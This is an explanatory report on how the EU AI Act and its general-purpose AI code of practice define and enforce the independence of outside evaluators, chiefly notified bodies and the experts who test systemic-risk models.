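# Independence rules for outside evaluators under the EU AI Act and its general-purpose AI code

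## The four kinds of outside evaluator in EU AI law

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages since. Most of them fall on the provider, commonly called the developer. The provider is the company or other body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

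Developers mostly check their own work. In four situations an outside person or organisation takes part, and the Act or the code of practice that supplements it requires them to be independent. The meaning of "independent" varies somewhat across the four. Much of the variation comes from the distinction the Act makes throughout between AI systems and general-purpose AI models.

### Systems and models

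An AI system is the thing somebody uses, such as a program that ranks job applications, a camera network that recognises faces, or the software in a surgical robot. The Act classifies systems by their purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with little or no risk. High-risk systems are in the level just below banned practices.

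The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan, and identifying people from their faces or other biometric data. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party assessment.

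For these systems, the EU reused its existing method for regulating products. Before selling a product, the provider must show that it meets the law's requirements, a process called conformity assessment, and put the CE marking on it. Either the provider does the assessment alone or an outside body does it. National authorities then monitor the market and can step in.

The method suits a product with a known purpose, such as a CV-sorting tool, because a tester can check whether it is accurate enough for that purpose. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

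The legal definition, quoted in the European Commission's explanation of the model rules, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different downstream systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Such a model has no single job. It may draft a letter in one product and write code in another, and its developer often doesn't know what the next customer will build on it.

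Some of these models fall into a more strictly regulated class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model enters this class when it reaches a defined level of capability or when the Commission designates it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission has named, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Developers must evaluate these models and assess and reduce the risks, but they do not need a certificate from a certification body before release.

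The Commission supervises them directly instead. *Article 88*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives it exclusive powers over the model rules and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the reason is to make the best use of centralised expertise. That seems sensible, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and the alternative was for 27 countries each to recruit a team able to examine the same ones.

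The boundary became slightly less clear in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Office now also supervises many AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, as well as systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of those systems is high-risk and needs outside certification, a certification body still assesses it, but on the Commission's behalf.

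### Who the outsiders are and who appoints them

Notified bodies certify high-risk systems. A notified body is typically a testing or certification firm. A national notifying authority designates it for particular types of system and then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which is where the name comes from. A provider that needs a certificate normally picks one of the designated bodies.

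Most kinds of high-risk system on the Annex III list do not need an outside assessment. Article 43 of the Act requires providers to assess their own systems under points 2 to 8 of that list, so only point 1, biometrics, can require an outside evaluator. The maker of a CV-sorting tool, or of software that scores loan applicants, therefore declares its own product compliant. For products such as medical devices, existing product law determines whether a third party must assess them. The European Parliament and Council made clear in the Omnibus that a manufacturer does not have to go to a third party merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component. They also removed machinery from this part of the Act and left it to the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must now add matching AI requirements.

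The remaining roles all concern models. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a company should, with some exceptions, have outside evaluators as well as its own staff test a systemic-risk model before releasing it. The company appoints these evaluators.

The Code also expects developers to give outside evaluators access to a model once it is on the market, because users find things that laboratories miss. The developer again decides which evaluators get access.

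Finally, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to find them through an open call or a public tender, or to choose them directly from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. This is the only role concerning models in which the company under examination does not appoint the evaluator, though the company can object to an expert if it gives reasons.

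### What independence protects against

Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a model and hires a small firm to test whether the model could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen. The developer chose the firm, pays its fee, decides how long it may use the model, and will decide next year whether to hire it again. If the results are borderline, the firm can favor the developer without lying. It can stop after fewer attempts, or write "inconclusive" where an unconnected evaluator would have written "worrying", and the developer will remember which firms were easy to work with. Anyone who later reads that outside experts tested the model and found no serious concern can't tell how much the firm's dependence on the developer affected that finding.

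Independence rules exist for that later reader, who may be a regulator, a customer or a member of the public. They can remove some of the reasons a competent tester might have to slant the result. The obvious reasons are fees and repeat business, but shareholdings and the hope of a job at the company also matter. The rules cannot make a tester competent, and a perfectly independent tester with two days of access may learn less than the developer's own staff.

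Three questions bring out how far the rules for each role manage this:

1. How do the rules define independence? They might exclude shared ownership, or recent contracts, or any financial tie at all, and they might look back one year or not at all.
2. Who verifies that a particular evaluator meets the definition? It could be a public authority, the developer, or nobody beyond the evaluator signing a declaration.
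3. Who chooses the evaluator for a particular job?

These questions are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one can hide a bad answer to another. If nobody checks whether evaluators meet a strict definition of independence, the definition relies on the honesty of the person signing the form. The testing firm in the example could pass a thorough check, with no shares in the developer and none of its former employees on staff, and still depend on the developer for its next contract. Only changing who chooses the evaluator addresses that problem. Even then, some dependence can remain, because an expert whom a regulator appoints repeatedly may come to rely on the regulator.

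### The Code and who has signed it

Binding EU law sets the independence rules for notified bodies and Commission-appointed experts, while the voluntary Code sets them for evaluators that developers engage before release or give access to afterwards.

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every developer of a general-purpose model. The third, Safety and Security, contains the rules on evaluators and is only for the small number of companies with systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the Commission and the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for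 developers to demonstrate compliance. A company that signs can use the Code to show the AI Office how it meets its duties, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty.

Following the Code gives a developer less legal certainty than following a harmonised standard under EU product law. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, so an authority must treat the product as compliant with the requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. The Code carries no such presumption. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the recitals to the Omnibus that codes of practice have "limited legal effect", and for that reason they removed the Commission's power to approve one by implementing act. A signatory that follows the Code on outside evaluators therefore has good but not conclusive evidence of compliance, and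 the AI Office can still find that the signatory has fallen short of the Act.

A company does not break the law merely by ignoring the Code. In its *General FAQ* on the Code, the European Commission tells developers that don't sign to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Act requires them to evaluate their systemic-risk models but does not explicitly require outsiders to take part. The detailed expectation of outside testing comes from the Code, so it is unsettled how much of that testing a non-signatory must arrange.

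The Commission currently lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as Aleph Alpha, Bria AI and Pleias, are smaller firms. The Safety and Security chapter will apply to them only if they start building systemic-risk models or choose to follow it for other models. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

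xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, but on outside evaluators it has taken on the same commitments as OpenAI or Google. Meta is the prominent refusal. Its objection, as Euronews (2025) reported, was that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong course on AI. Meta must still obey the Act.

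### When the rules apply

The duties on models came first, and those on high-risk systems come last. The dates below include the Digital Omnibus changes.

| Date | What begins | Outside evaluators concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities | Evaluators engaged before release or given access after it; notifying authorities can start designating notified bodies |
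| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties | Experts appointed by the Commission |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | Notified bodies for biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I | Notified bodies for those products |

The duties thus bound model developers for a year before the Commission could use its enforcement powers. The AI Office spent that year in what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still prefers to begin with these. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information soon afterwards, on 29 August 2026, and that independent external evaluation of models was one of the subjects.

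The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first date, and delayed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The second reason is plausible because Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

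The delay does not apply to the rules on notified bodies, which are in a separate section of the Act. A national authority can designate a notified body today, and the body must meet the independence requirements, but no provider yet needs its certificate under the Act. Some never will, because a system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly (systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case). For now, the evaluators with the longest history in EU product law have no compulsory work under the AI Act, while testing of the most advanced models relies on evaluators whom the developers appoint under a voluntary code.

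## What independence means for notified bodies

Article 31 of the AI Act sets out the requirements a testing or certification firm must meet to work as a notified body. The Digital Omnibus did not change any of the article's twelve paragraphs. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, the Commission's online copy of the law as at 27 July 2026, labels amended passages and labels none in this article. The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* skip from Article 30 to Article 40, so Articles 32 and 33, on standards and subcontractors, also keep their original wording.

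The Act does not define independence. ISO/IEC 17000, the certification industry's standard vocabulary, defines it as the freedom of a person or organisation from the control or authority of another. The definition appears in *Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020) by European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of the national bodies that accredit certifiers, meaning they check and vouch for them. Under this definition, a firm can be independent of a company that pays it, as long as the company cannot give it orders.

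Impartiality is a separate idea, which ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for firms that certify management systems, defines as objectivity. A note quoted by the Italian accreditation body Accredia (2019) explains that objectivity means having no conflicts of interest, or having resolved them so that they don't harm the work. Control and conflicts of interest need different rules, and Article 31 has some for each. It forbids certain relationships and sets requirements for how a notified body organises itself and what resources it keeps.

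### Prohibited relationships

Under Article 31(4), a notified body must be independent of the provider whose high-risk AI system it assesses. The usual wording in EU product law requires little more than this. *Regulation (EU) 2016/424 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), on cable cars, for instance, requires a third party independent of the organisation and the component it assesses. The AI Act also requires independence from any other operator with an economic interest in the system and from the provider's competitors.

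According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 31*, an "operator" is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. An airport that has ordered a face-recognition system is a deployer, so a subsidiary of the airport could not certify the system. The definition does not cover a venture fund with a stake in the provider or a company that sold the provider training data, although both gain if the system is certified. If such a fund also owned the certifier, an authority would have to object on other grounds, for example that the fund's stake in the provider is large enough to make the provider and the certifier dependent on each other.

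The rule on competitors prevents a rival from using a certifier to delay a product or learn how it works. Read strictly, it would also prevent ordinary business, because certification firms usually work for several competing companies. The ISO definition suggests a workable reading, in which a rival may be a client of the notified body but may not own or direct it. Article 31 doesn't state this distinction. Its one exception allows a body to use assessed systems that its operations require, and its staff to use them privately.

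Under Article 31(5), a conformity assessment body, its top managers and the staff who carry out assessments may not be directly involved in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems, or represent anyone who is. They also may not do anything else that might conflict with their independence of judgement or their integrity, and the paragraph gives consultancy as its one example.

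The first of these bans is oddly broad because Article 31(5) refers to high-risk AI systems in general. The matching clause in the EU's template for product laws, Decision No 768/2008/EC, forbids involvement only with "those products", meaning the ones the body assesses. EA's *Question 6.22*, a website answer explaining that the consultancy rules bind the body and all its personnel, reproduces that clause. If Article 31(5) is taken literally, a firm that certifies only medical software would break the law if its personnel department sorted applications with an AI tool, since CV-sorting is a high-risk use, and nobody can have intended that.

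Notified bodies for recreational craft complained to EA that accreditation bodies were objecting to assessors who had once worked as consultants in the boat industry, even where the assessor had no connection with the manufacturer or the boat. The notified bodies had hired such people for 25 years without trouble. In *Question 6.33*, published in March 2026, EA replied that only the European Court of Justice could settle the meaning of the clause, but that a common interpretation would be narrower than the one the accreditation bodies were applying. Under that interpretation, people must not assess the outcome of work they contributed to, including advice on a component later used in the product. Work for unrelated companies in the same sector would not disqualify them.

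The same reading would make sense of Article 31(5), because without that reading notified bodies could hardly hire anyone who has built the systems they assess. It fits the boat directive better than the AI Act, though, since only the directive contains the words "those products". A good place to settle the point would be the guidelines the Commission plans on the competences and designation of these bodies, which appear in a list of planned guidance on IPEX, the document exchange for the EU's parliaments.

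### Required organisation and resources

A ban on certain relationships works only if someone notices them, so Article 31(6) requires a notified body to document and apply procedures that safeguard impartiality throughout its organisation, personnel and assessments. The Article does not specify what the procedures must contain. Typical ones might include a register of past clients, declarations of interest from staff, and a rule that one person evaluates a product while another reviews the file and decides on the certificate. Article 31(3) also requires the body's structure and reporting lines to give others confidence in its results.

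The confidentiality rule in Article 31(7) supports the rule on competitors, because a body that has tested two rival systems knows things about each that the other's developer would like to know. The body's procedures must bind its committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors as well as its employees. Staff must keep what they learn in their work secret from everyone except the notifying authorities of the country where they work, unless another law requires disclosure. As a result, outsiders will rarely see the evidence behind a certificate. Article 31(8) also requires procedures that take account of the provider's size and sector and its system's complexity, so a five-person start-up should not face the same process as a multinational.

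The provisions on resources are less obviously about independence. A notified body must carry liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. It must work with "the highest degree of professional integrity" and have the necessary competence in the field. Article 31(11) requires it to always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI system and the data behind them, and to be able to evaluate for itself the work outside parties do on its behalf.

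That last duty matters because a body can be free of a provider's control and still be unable to disagree with it. If nobody at the body understands how error rates in face recognition vary with lighting or skin tone, it would have to accept the explanation of the provider's engineers, even if its conflict-of-interest procedures were excellent.

Article 43(3), as restated by the Omnibus, indicates which paragraphs of Article 31 the legislators consider essential. It lets bodies already notified under certain product laws assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, provided their compliance with Article 31(4), (5), (10) and (11) has already been checked. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. The listed paragraphs cover prohibited relationships and competence, but not the duty in 31(6) to have impartiality procedures. This omission is strange,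 though its practical effect may be small because product laws usually contain a similar duty.

### Subsidiaries and subcontractors

Article 33, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 33 Subsidiaries of Notified Bodies and Subcontracting*, prevents a notified body from avoiding these requirements by outsourcing its work. If a body gives assessment tasks to a subcontractor or a subsidiary, it must ensure that the other firm also meets Article 31, tell the notifying authority, and take full responsibility for the result. It must publish a list of its subsidiaries. For five years after a subcontract ends, it must keep the documents on the subcontractor's qualifications and work available to the authority.

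The provider must agree to any such arrangement. This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets such as source code, but it also lets the provider refuse a specialist laboratory it considers too demanding. Article 33 does not require the provider to give a reason.

Article 33 applies to the firms that do the notified body's work, but not to a parent or sister company that takes no part in the assessment.

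### The accreditation standards

Much of the practical detail comes from standards that certifiers already follow. Article 32, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 32 Presumption of Conformity with Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies*, gives certifiers the same kind of presumption of conformity that manufacturers have. A certifier that meets the relevant harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the parts of Article 31 that those standards cover. If a standard has no rule on AI expertise, for example, meeting it creates no presumption that the certifier has that expertise.

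*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), an article by staff of the German accreditation body, reports that neither the EU nor any member state has prescribed a particular standard for the bodies that will certify biometric systems. However, EA has chosen ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for firms that certify products, processes and services, in its updated report on accreditation for notification (EA, 2026). EA preferred it to the obvious alternative, ISO/IEC 17021-1, because a notified body under the AI Act examines the system's technical documentation as well as the provider's quality-management system, meaning its internal rules for designing, testing and monitoring what it sells.

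Under EA's rules, its preferred standards have been mandatory for national accreditation bodies since April 2023, unless the notifying authority has published a different choice. The notifying authorities themselves are free to choose, so Jacobs and colleagues are also right to describe the standards as not legally binding. For AI inside products, the standard depends on the product law and the procedure. ISO/IEC 17065 is again the usual choice, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to some procedures for machinery, boats and radio equipment, with an added requirement that the auditor know the product.

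The standards require a certifier to identify threats to its impartiality and remove or reduce them. The threats that recur in EA's consultancy guidance are self-review (a firm judging its own work), self-interest (gaining from a particular result) and over-familiarity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, even a certifier's income from the client is a potential threat. The standards forbid relationships that cannot be made safe, including consultancy for a client.

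The two standards differ on how long someone who has advised a client must wait before working on its certification. ISO/IEC 17065 requires an "appropriate" interval between giving the advice and reviewing or deciding on the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1, as EA summarises it in its answer to the boat sector, recognises a gap of at least two years as adequate. A mandatory EA document (EA, 2020) requires accreditation bodies to apply the stricter provision where a standard and the law overlap, so a standard can add to Article 31 but cannot relax it. EA has since revised that document and added a chapter on subcontracting, which accreditation bodies have a year to put into practice.

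### When a certifier has advised its client

Suppose a company makes software that identifies people in live camera footage. Because the system is biometric, the company can assess it alone only if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, Jacobs and colleagues explain, a notified body must examine the company's quality-management system and technical documentation. The company has no quality-management system, so it hires a firm that writes the procedures, trains the staff to follow them and helps set up the monitoring of errors after release. Six months later the firm, which has since become a notified body, applies to certify the product.

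The ban on consultancy in the second half of Article 31(5) rules this out. The firm would be judging whether its own procedures are good enough, and any serious fault it found would be in work it had charged for. Article 31(4) does not clearly prevent the arrangement, because the contract is over and the company neither owns nor controls the firm. The first half of 31(5) is also a weak basis, because writing quality procedures is arguably not direct involvement in designing the software.

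EA's 2020 guidance reaches the same result and goes further. It treats helping any manufacturer implement the conformity requirements as unacceptable, even one the body does not certify, because the body would gain an interest in how the companies it advises fare against their competitors. A firm that sells such help therefore could not solve the problem by sending its clients to another notified body. It would have to stop selling the service in the field where it wants to certify.

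Other services are less clear-cut. The guidance covers sixteen activities, of which these bear on the example:

| What the firm did for the company | Can it then certify the product? |
|---|---|
| Gave a standard course on the legal requirements, from a public list | Yes |
| Gave a course built around the company's own activities | No |
| Supplied blank templates for the technical file | Yes, if they are generic and publicly available |
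| Ran tests during the design phase | Yes, if staff recommend no solutions and other people do the assessment |
| Took part in design choices that help the company show compliance | No |
| Carried out internal audits before the company became a client | After at least two years, and a check for conflicts |

The dividing line is whether the firm tells the company what to do about its own product. This line is sensible but hard to enforce, because a trainer can cross it by answering a question during a break, with no record of the exchange. The guidance also predates the AI Act and is only advisory, so a notifying authority could draw the line elsewhere.

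Article 31(5) sets no time limit after which old advice stops mattering. If the firm wrote the procedures five years ago and the company has since replaced them, the firm would have little of its own work to review. If the procedures are still in use, EA's principle that people should not assess the outcome of their own work seems to apply however many years have passed.

The most debatable variation is one in which the advice came from a sister company, a consultancy in the same corporate group as the notified body but a separate legal entity. Article 31(5) binds the notified body, its managers and its assessors. Article 33 does not apply, because the consultancy does none of the assessment. EA's list covers the certifier and the legal entity it belongs to, but not a sister company. ISO/IEC 17065 permits the arrangement only if the people who manage the certifier, or who review and decide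 on certificates, have no part in the consultancy's work, and the consultancy's people have no part in theirs.

So the group can probably sell both the advice and the certificate if it keeps the staff separate. Separation stops people from assessing their own work, but the same shareholders still profit from both contracts, and refusing a certificate would still embarrass another company in the group. An authority that found this unacceptable could reasonably argue under Article 31(6) that no procedure adequately safeguards impartiality in such a group, though it would have no specific rule to support that argument.

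### What Article 31 leaves out

Article 31 does not specify who pays the notified body. In practice, the provider pays it under a contract, and Article 62 reflects this arrangement by requiring lower assessment fees for smaller providers. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. Article 31 does not address that criticism or limit the share of a body's income that may come from one client. A small certifier could earn most of its revenue from a single maker of biometric systems and still satisfy 31(4), because being a large customer does not give the maker control over the certifier.

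Article 31 sets no waiting period for staff who move between working for AI providers and assessing them. The standards partly supply one for consultants who become assessors, but Article 31 has no rule for an assessor who certifies a company's system in March and joins the company in April. It also does not require rotation, so one person could lead the assessments of the same provider for twenty years.

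The AI Act also leaves out the rule on pay in the EU's template for product laws, and this omission is harder to explain. The rule forbids a body to tie the pay of its managers and assessors to the number of assessments they carry out or to the results. The template also requires freedom from pressures and inducements, "particularly financial". Article 31(10) drops those words, though it keeps the template's phrase about professional integrity. A bonus for every certificate granted would surely breach the general duty of impartiality in Article 31(6), but an authority would have to argue the point, whereas under most product laws it could cite the rule on pay.

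The phrase "conflict of interest" appears in the Act's preamble but not in Article 31. *Recital 126* (Mishcon de Reya) lists independence, competence and the absence of conflicts of interest as conditions for notification. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own.

### The Medical Device Regulation and the case for general wording

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, has much more detailed independence rules for notified bodies. Passages in its Annex VII closely match Article 31(4) and 31(6) of the AI Act, so the Act evidently drew on them, but it omits other provisions. The medical rules state that a notified body may assess competing manufacturers, which would settle the question about competitors. They forbid a body to have links with an organisation that gives manufacturers consultancy on the devices or processes under assessment, which would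 cover the sister company. They also allow general training that is not specific to a client.

The rules also cover staff. An assessor who used to work for a manufacturer, or advised it, may not assess that manufacturer or its group for three years. Staff pay may not depend on the results of assessments, and top managers must publish declarations of interest. Another annex of the same regulation requires rotation and generally limits a lead auditor to three consecutive years with one manufacturer. Under these rules, the manufacturer still pays the body, and there is no limit on the body's income from one client.

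Some of the difference is justified. As EA points out in its 2026 report, the medical regulations do not use accreditation to demonstrate the competence of notified bodies. The law itself therefore has to contain the details that other sectors find in ISO standards. Under the AI Act, Article 32 and accreditation can supply many of those details, and standards bodies can revise a standard without waiting for Parliament and the member states to amend a regulation.

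The supply of experts is a second argument for general wording. The boat sector told EA that if accreditation bodies treated past consultancy as a threat, its notified bodies could hire only graduates with no experience. Biometric AI is at least as specialised, and many of the people who can test it have worked for the companies that make it. In a small profession, a fixed three-year ban might leave a notified body with nobody qualified to lead an assessment, which would breach Article 31(11). General wording lets an authority accept an assessor who advised the client briefly, long ago, on something unrelated.

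The drawback of flexible rules is that their meaning can change without an amendment. The boat sector's notified bodies relied on one interpretation for 25 years before accreditation bodies began to object. The standards also change. Accredia's *Revisions of accreditation regulations of certification and inspection department* (2026) records that the new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, abolishes the traditional classes of body, including type A, which EA had used to specify third-party independence for several product laws.

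General wording seems defensible for the consultancy ban because cases differ and EA has already worked through many of them. It is less convincing for linked companies, performance pay and dependence on one client. Notified bodies would lose little scarce expertise if there were specific rules on these, and an authority cannot derive a percentage or a number of years from the word "independent".

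## Who checks notified bodies, and how providers choose them

To become a notified body, a firm must convince an authority in its own country that it satisfies Article 31. The Commission and the other member states can then object. Once the firm has the status, it still needs clients, and in most cases the provider decides which notified body to hire.

### From application to designation

To become a notified body, a firm applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. Article 29, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces as *Article 29 Application of A Conformity Assessment Body for Notification*, requires the firm to describe the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to understand. The firm attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise, it must supply enough documents for the authority to verify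 that it complies with Article 31 and to keep monitoring it.

The German trade article *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung* explains that the national accreditation bodies that issue these certificates review one another through EA. This gives officials in Portugal some reason to trust a Dutch certificate, even if they have never heard of the firm that holds it.

The notifying authority must have no conflicts of interest with the firms it examines. Article 28, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 28 Notifying Authorities*, forbids it from doing notified bodies' work or selling consultancy. For example, a state institute that certifies face-recognition software could not also decide which of its rivals may certify it. The officials who assess a firm may not decide whether to notify it. The authority also needs enough staff who understand computing, AI and law. This may be the hardest condition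 to meet, because certifiers and AI companies want to hire the same people.

A member state may leave the assessment and later monitoring to its accreditation body. This avoids duplication, but the authority may then know little about the firm beyond what the accreditation body reports.

If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it is not. These periods are unchanged from the original text, given in SpringLex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024). The firm can start work if nobody objects. If somebody does, the Commission consults the member state and the firm and then decides. Two weeks is enough to notice a missing certificate but hardly enough to discover that a foreign firm's sister company advises the providers it hopes to certify, so in practice the home country's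 authority has to find such conflicts when it examines the firm.

The Digital Omnibus added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the text Parliament adopted, lists three codes for biometric systems (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition). Another eleven codes refer to product laws, and eight refer to technologies, ranging from expert systems to generative and agentic AI. The codes should make it harder for a body to take on systems it doesn't understand, but they don't cover its independence.

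### A single application for existing certifiers

Many of the firms that will certify AI in products already certify the products themselves. The Omnibus lets such a firm use one application and one assessment for both the AI Act and the product law. A firm that works under several product laws applies only once under the AI Act, and the designation then covers all of them.

This option exists only where the product law also provides for a joint procedure. The recitals give the two medical-device regulations as examples. Unless a member state decides otherwise, the authority that already supervises the firm under the product law handles the application. That authority will know the firm's history and clients, which helps it judge independence, but if its experience is with products such as hip implants, it may struggle to judge whether the firm can test a neural network. The recitals call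 for "the same level of scrutiny" as before but don't explain how an authority should make up for missing expertise.

According to the recitals, for 18 months after the Omnibus enters into force, existing certifiers may assess AI before being designated under the Act. This power would then expire about six months before the duties on AI in products begin, so it would cover only assessments that manufacturers request early. Article 43(3) itself sets a deadline for applying for designation but no end date for the power, so a body that applied in time could argue that it may continue until the authority decides. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a slow authority could leave manufacturers without an assessor when the law starts to require one.

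### How a body loses its status

After designating a notified body, the notifying authority depends heavily on information from that body. Under Article 45, the body must report the certificates it issues, refuses, suspends or withdraws. On request, it must also disclose its other activities, including subcontracting, and hand over its clients' documentation. The Act requires regular monitoring but doesn't specify how often.

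If the authority has good reason to think a body no longer meets Article 31, or is neglecting its duties, Article 36 requires it to investigate without delay and hear the body's side. If it finds a failure, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The body then has ten days to tell its clients. The authority must also assess the effect on existing certificates and report to the Commission and the other member states within three months.

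The rules on those certificates, as set out in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, try not to punish providers for their certifier's failings:

| Event | What happens to the certificates |
|---|---|
| The body stops work voluntarily | They can stay valid for nine months if another body agrees in writing to take responsibility; it must fully reassess the systems in that time |
| The authority suspends or restricts the designation | They stay valid if the authority confirms within a month that there is no risk and sets a timetable for repairs, or if the body issues no relevant certificates meanwhile and it or a replacement monitors the existing ones |
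| The authority withdraws the designation | They stay valid for nine months, with possible extensions, if the provider's national authority confirms that there is no risk and another body takes over at once |
| The body should never have issued the certificate | The authority must make the body suspend or withdraw it within a reasonable period |

The arrangements for withdrawing a body's designation depend on another body being available. If only one or two bodies in the EU can assess emotion-recognition systems, withdrawing one's designation could force its clients off the market even if their products are sound. An authority would probably hesitate to do that over a conflict of interest that has not yet led to a bad certificate, though it could restrict the body's work instead. The threat of losing designation is therefore weakest when there are few bodies, as is likely in the first years.

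The Commission can step in if a national authority is too lenient. *Article 37 Challenge to the competence of notified bodies* requires it to investigate when there is reason to doubt that a body is competent or still satisfies Article 31. It first asks the member state to correct the problem. If the member state does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation after a vote in a committee of member-state representatives. Article 37 does not specify who may raise the doubts, so a complaint from a rival certifier could presumably start an investigation.

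### Designations by late 2026

Article 35 requires the Commission to publish a list of designated bodies, which is the authoritative source for how many there are. Industry reports give no total for late 2026. The clearest progress they record is that one firm has been accredited, a step that comes before designation.

DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company based in Stuttgart, announced in March 2026 that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric systems under the Act. Its accreditation covers remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Accreditation alone does not authorise a firm to conduct assessments, although Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported it as official authorisation. A notifying authority must still designate DEKRA and notify the Commission. The announcement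 mentions neither step, so it doesn't show that any body had completed the process.

According to the announcement, manufacturers can also rely on DEKRA to "navigate the most demanding regulatory requirements". This is probably just marketing, but a notified body has to be careful with such promises, because helping a particular client comply could amount to the consultancy that Article 31 forbids.

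The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, although the company has its headquarters in Germany. This isn't improper, but it suggests that a certification group with subsidiaries in several countries can choose where to apply, and so has some choice over who examines it.

One cause of delay is that some member states have not yet set up the authorities to which firms must apply. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU*, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities. Many had announced nothing or had not yet put their choices into law. The few draft plans it covers centralise the notifying role but divide market surveillance among several authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports the same problem in medical devices, where some member states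 were late in appointing the authorities that designate certifiers.

Late standards may also have contributed, because a firm has difficulty proving it can assess AI systems before it knows which technical requirements to apply. The postponement of the high-risk duties removed much of the urgency.

Medical certifiers already have a large backlog. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a vendor's press release, estimates that 51 active bodies have more than 15,000 applications waiting. It also cites a Commission survey in which 71% of the bodies said a product certificate took more than 13 months. The vendor has an interest in stressing the delay because it sells software to speed up these reviews, but the figures suggest that these bodies have little spare capacity to assess AI systems.

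### When a provider needs a notified body

The Commission can by delegated act extend outside assessment beyond biometrics to the other seven groups of uses in Annex III, but Article 43(6) requires it to consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. A shortage could therefore become a reason to keep self-assessment.

For biometric systems, the need for a notified body depends on technical standards. A provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications where these are available, may choose between assessing itself and hiring a notified body. It must hire one in any of these situations:

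- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- the provider has applied only part of a harmonised standard, or none of it;
- common specifications exist in place of a standard, but the provider has not applied them;
- the EU has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the duty covers only the restricted part.

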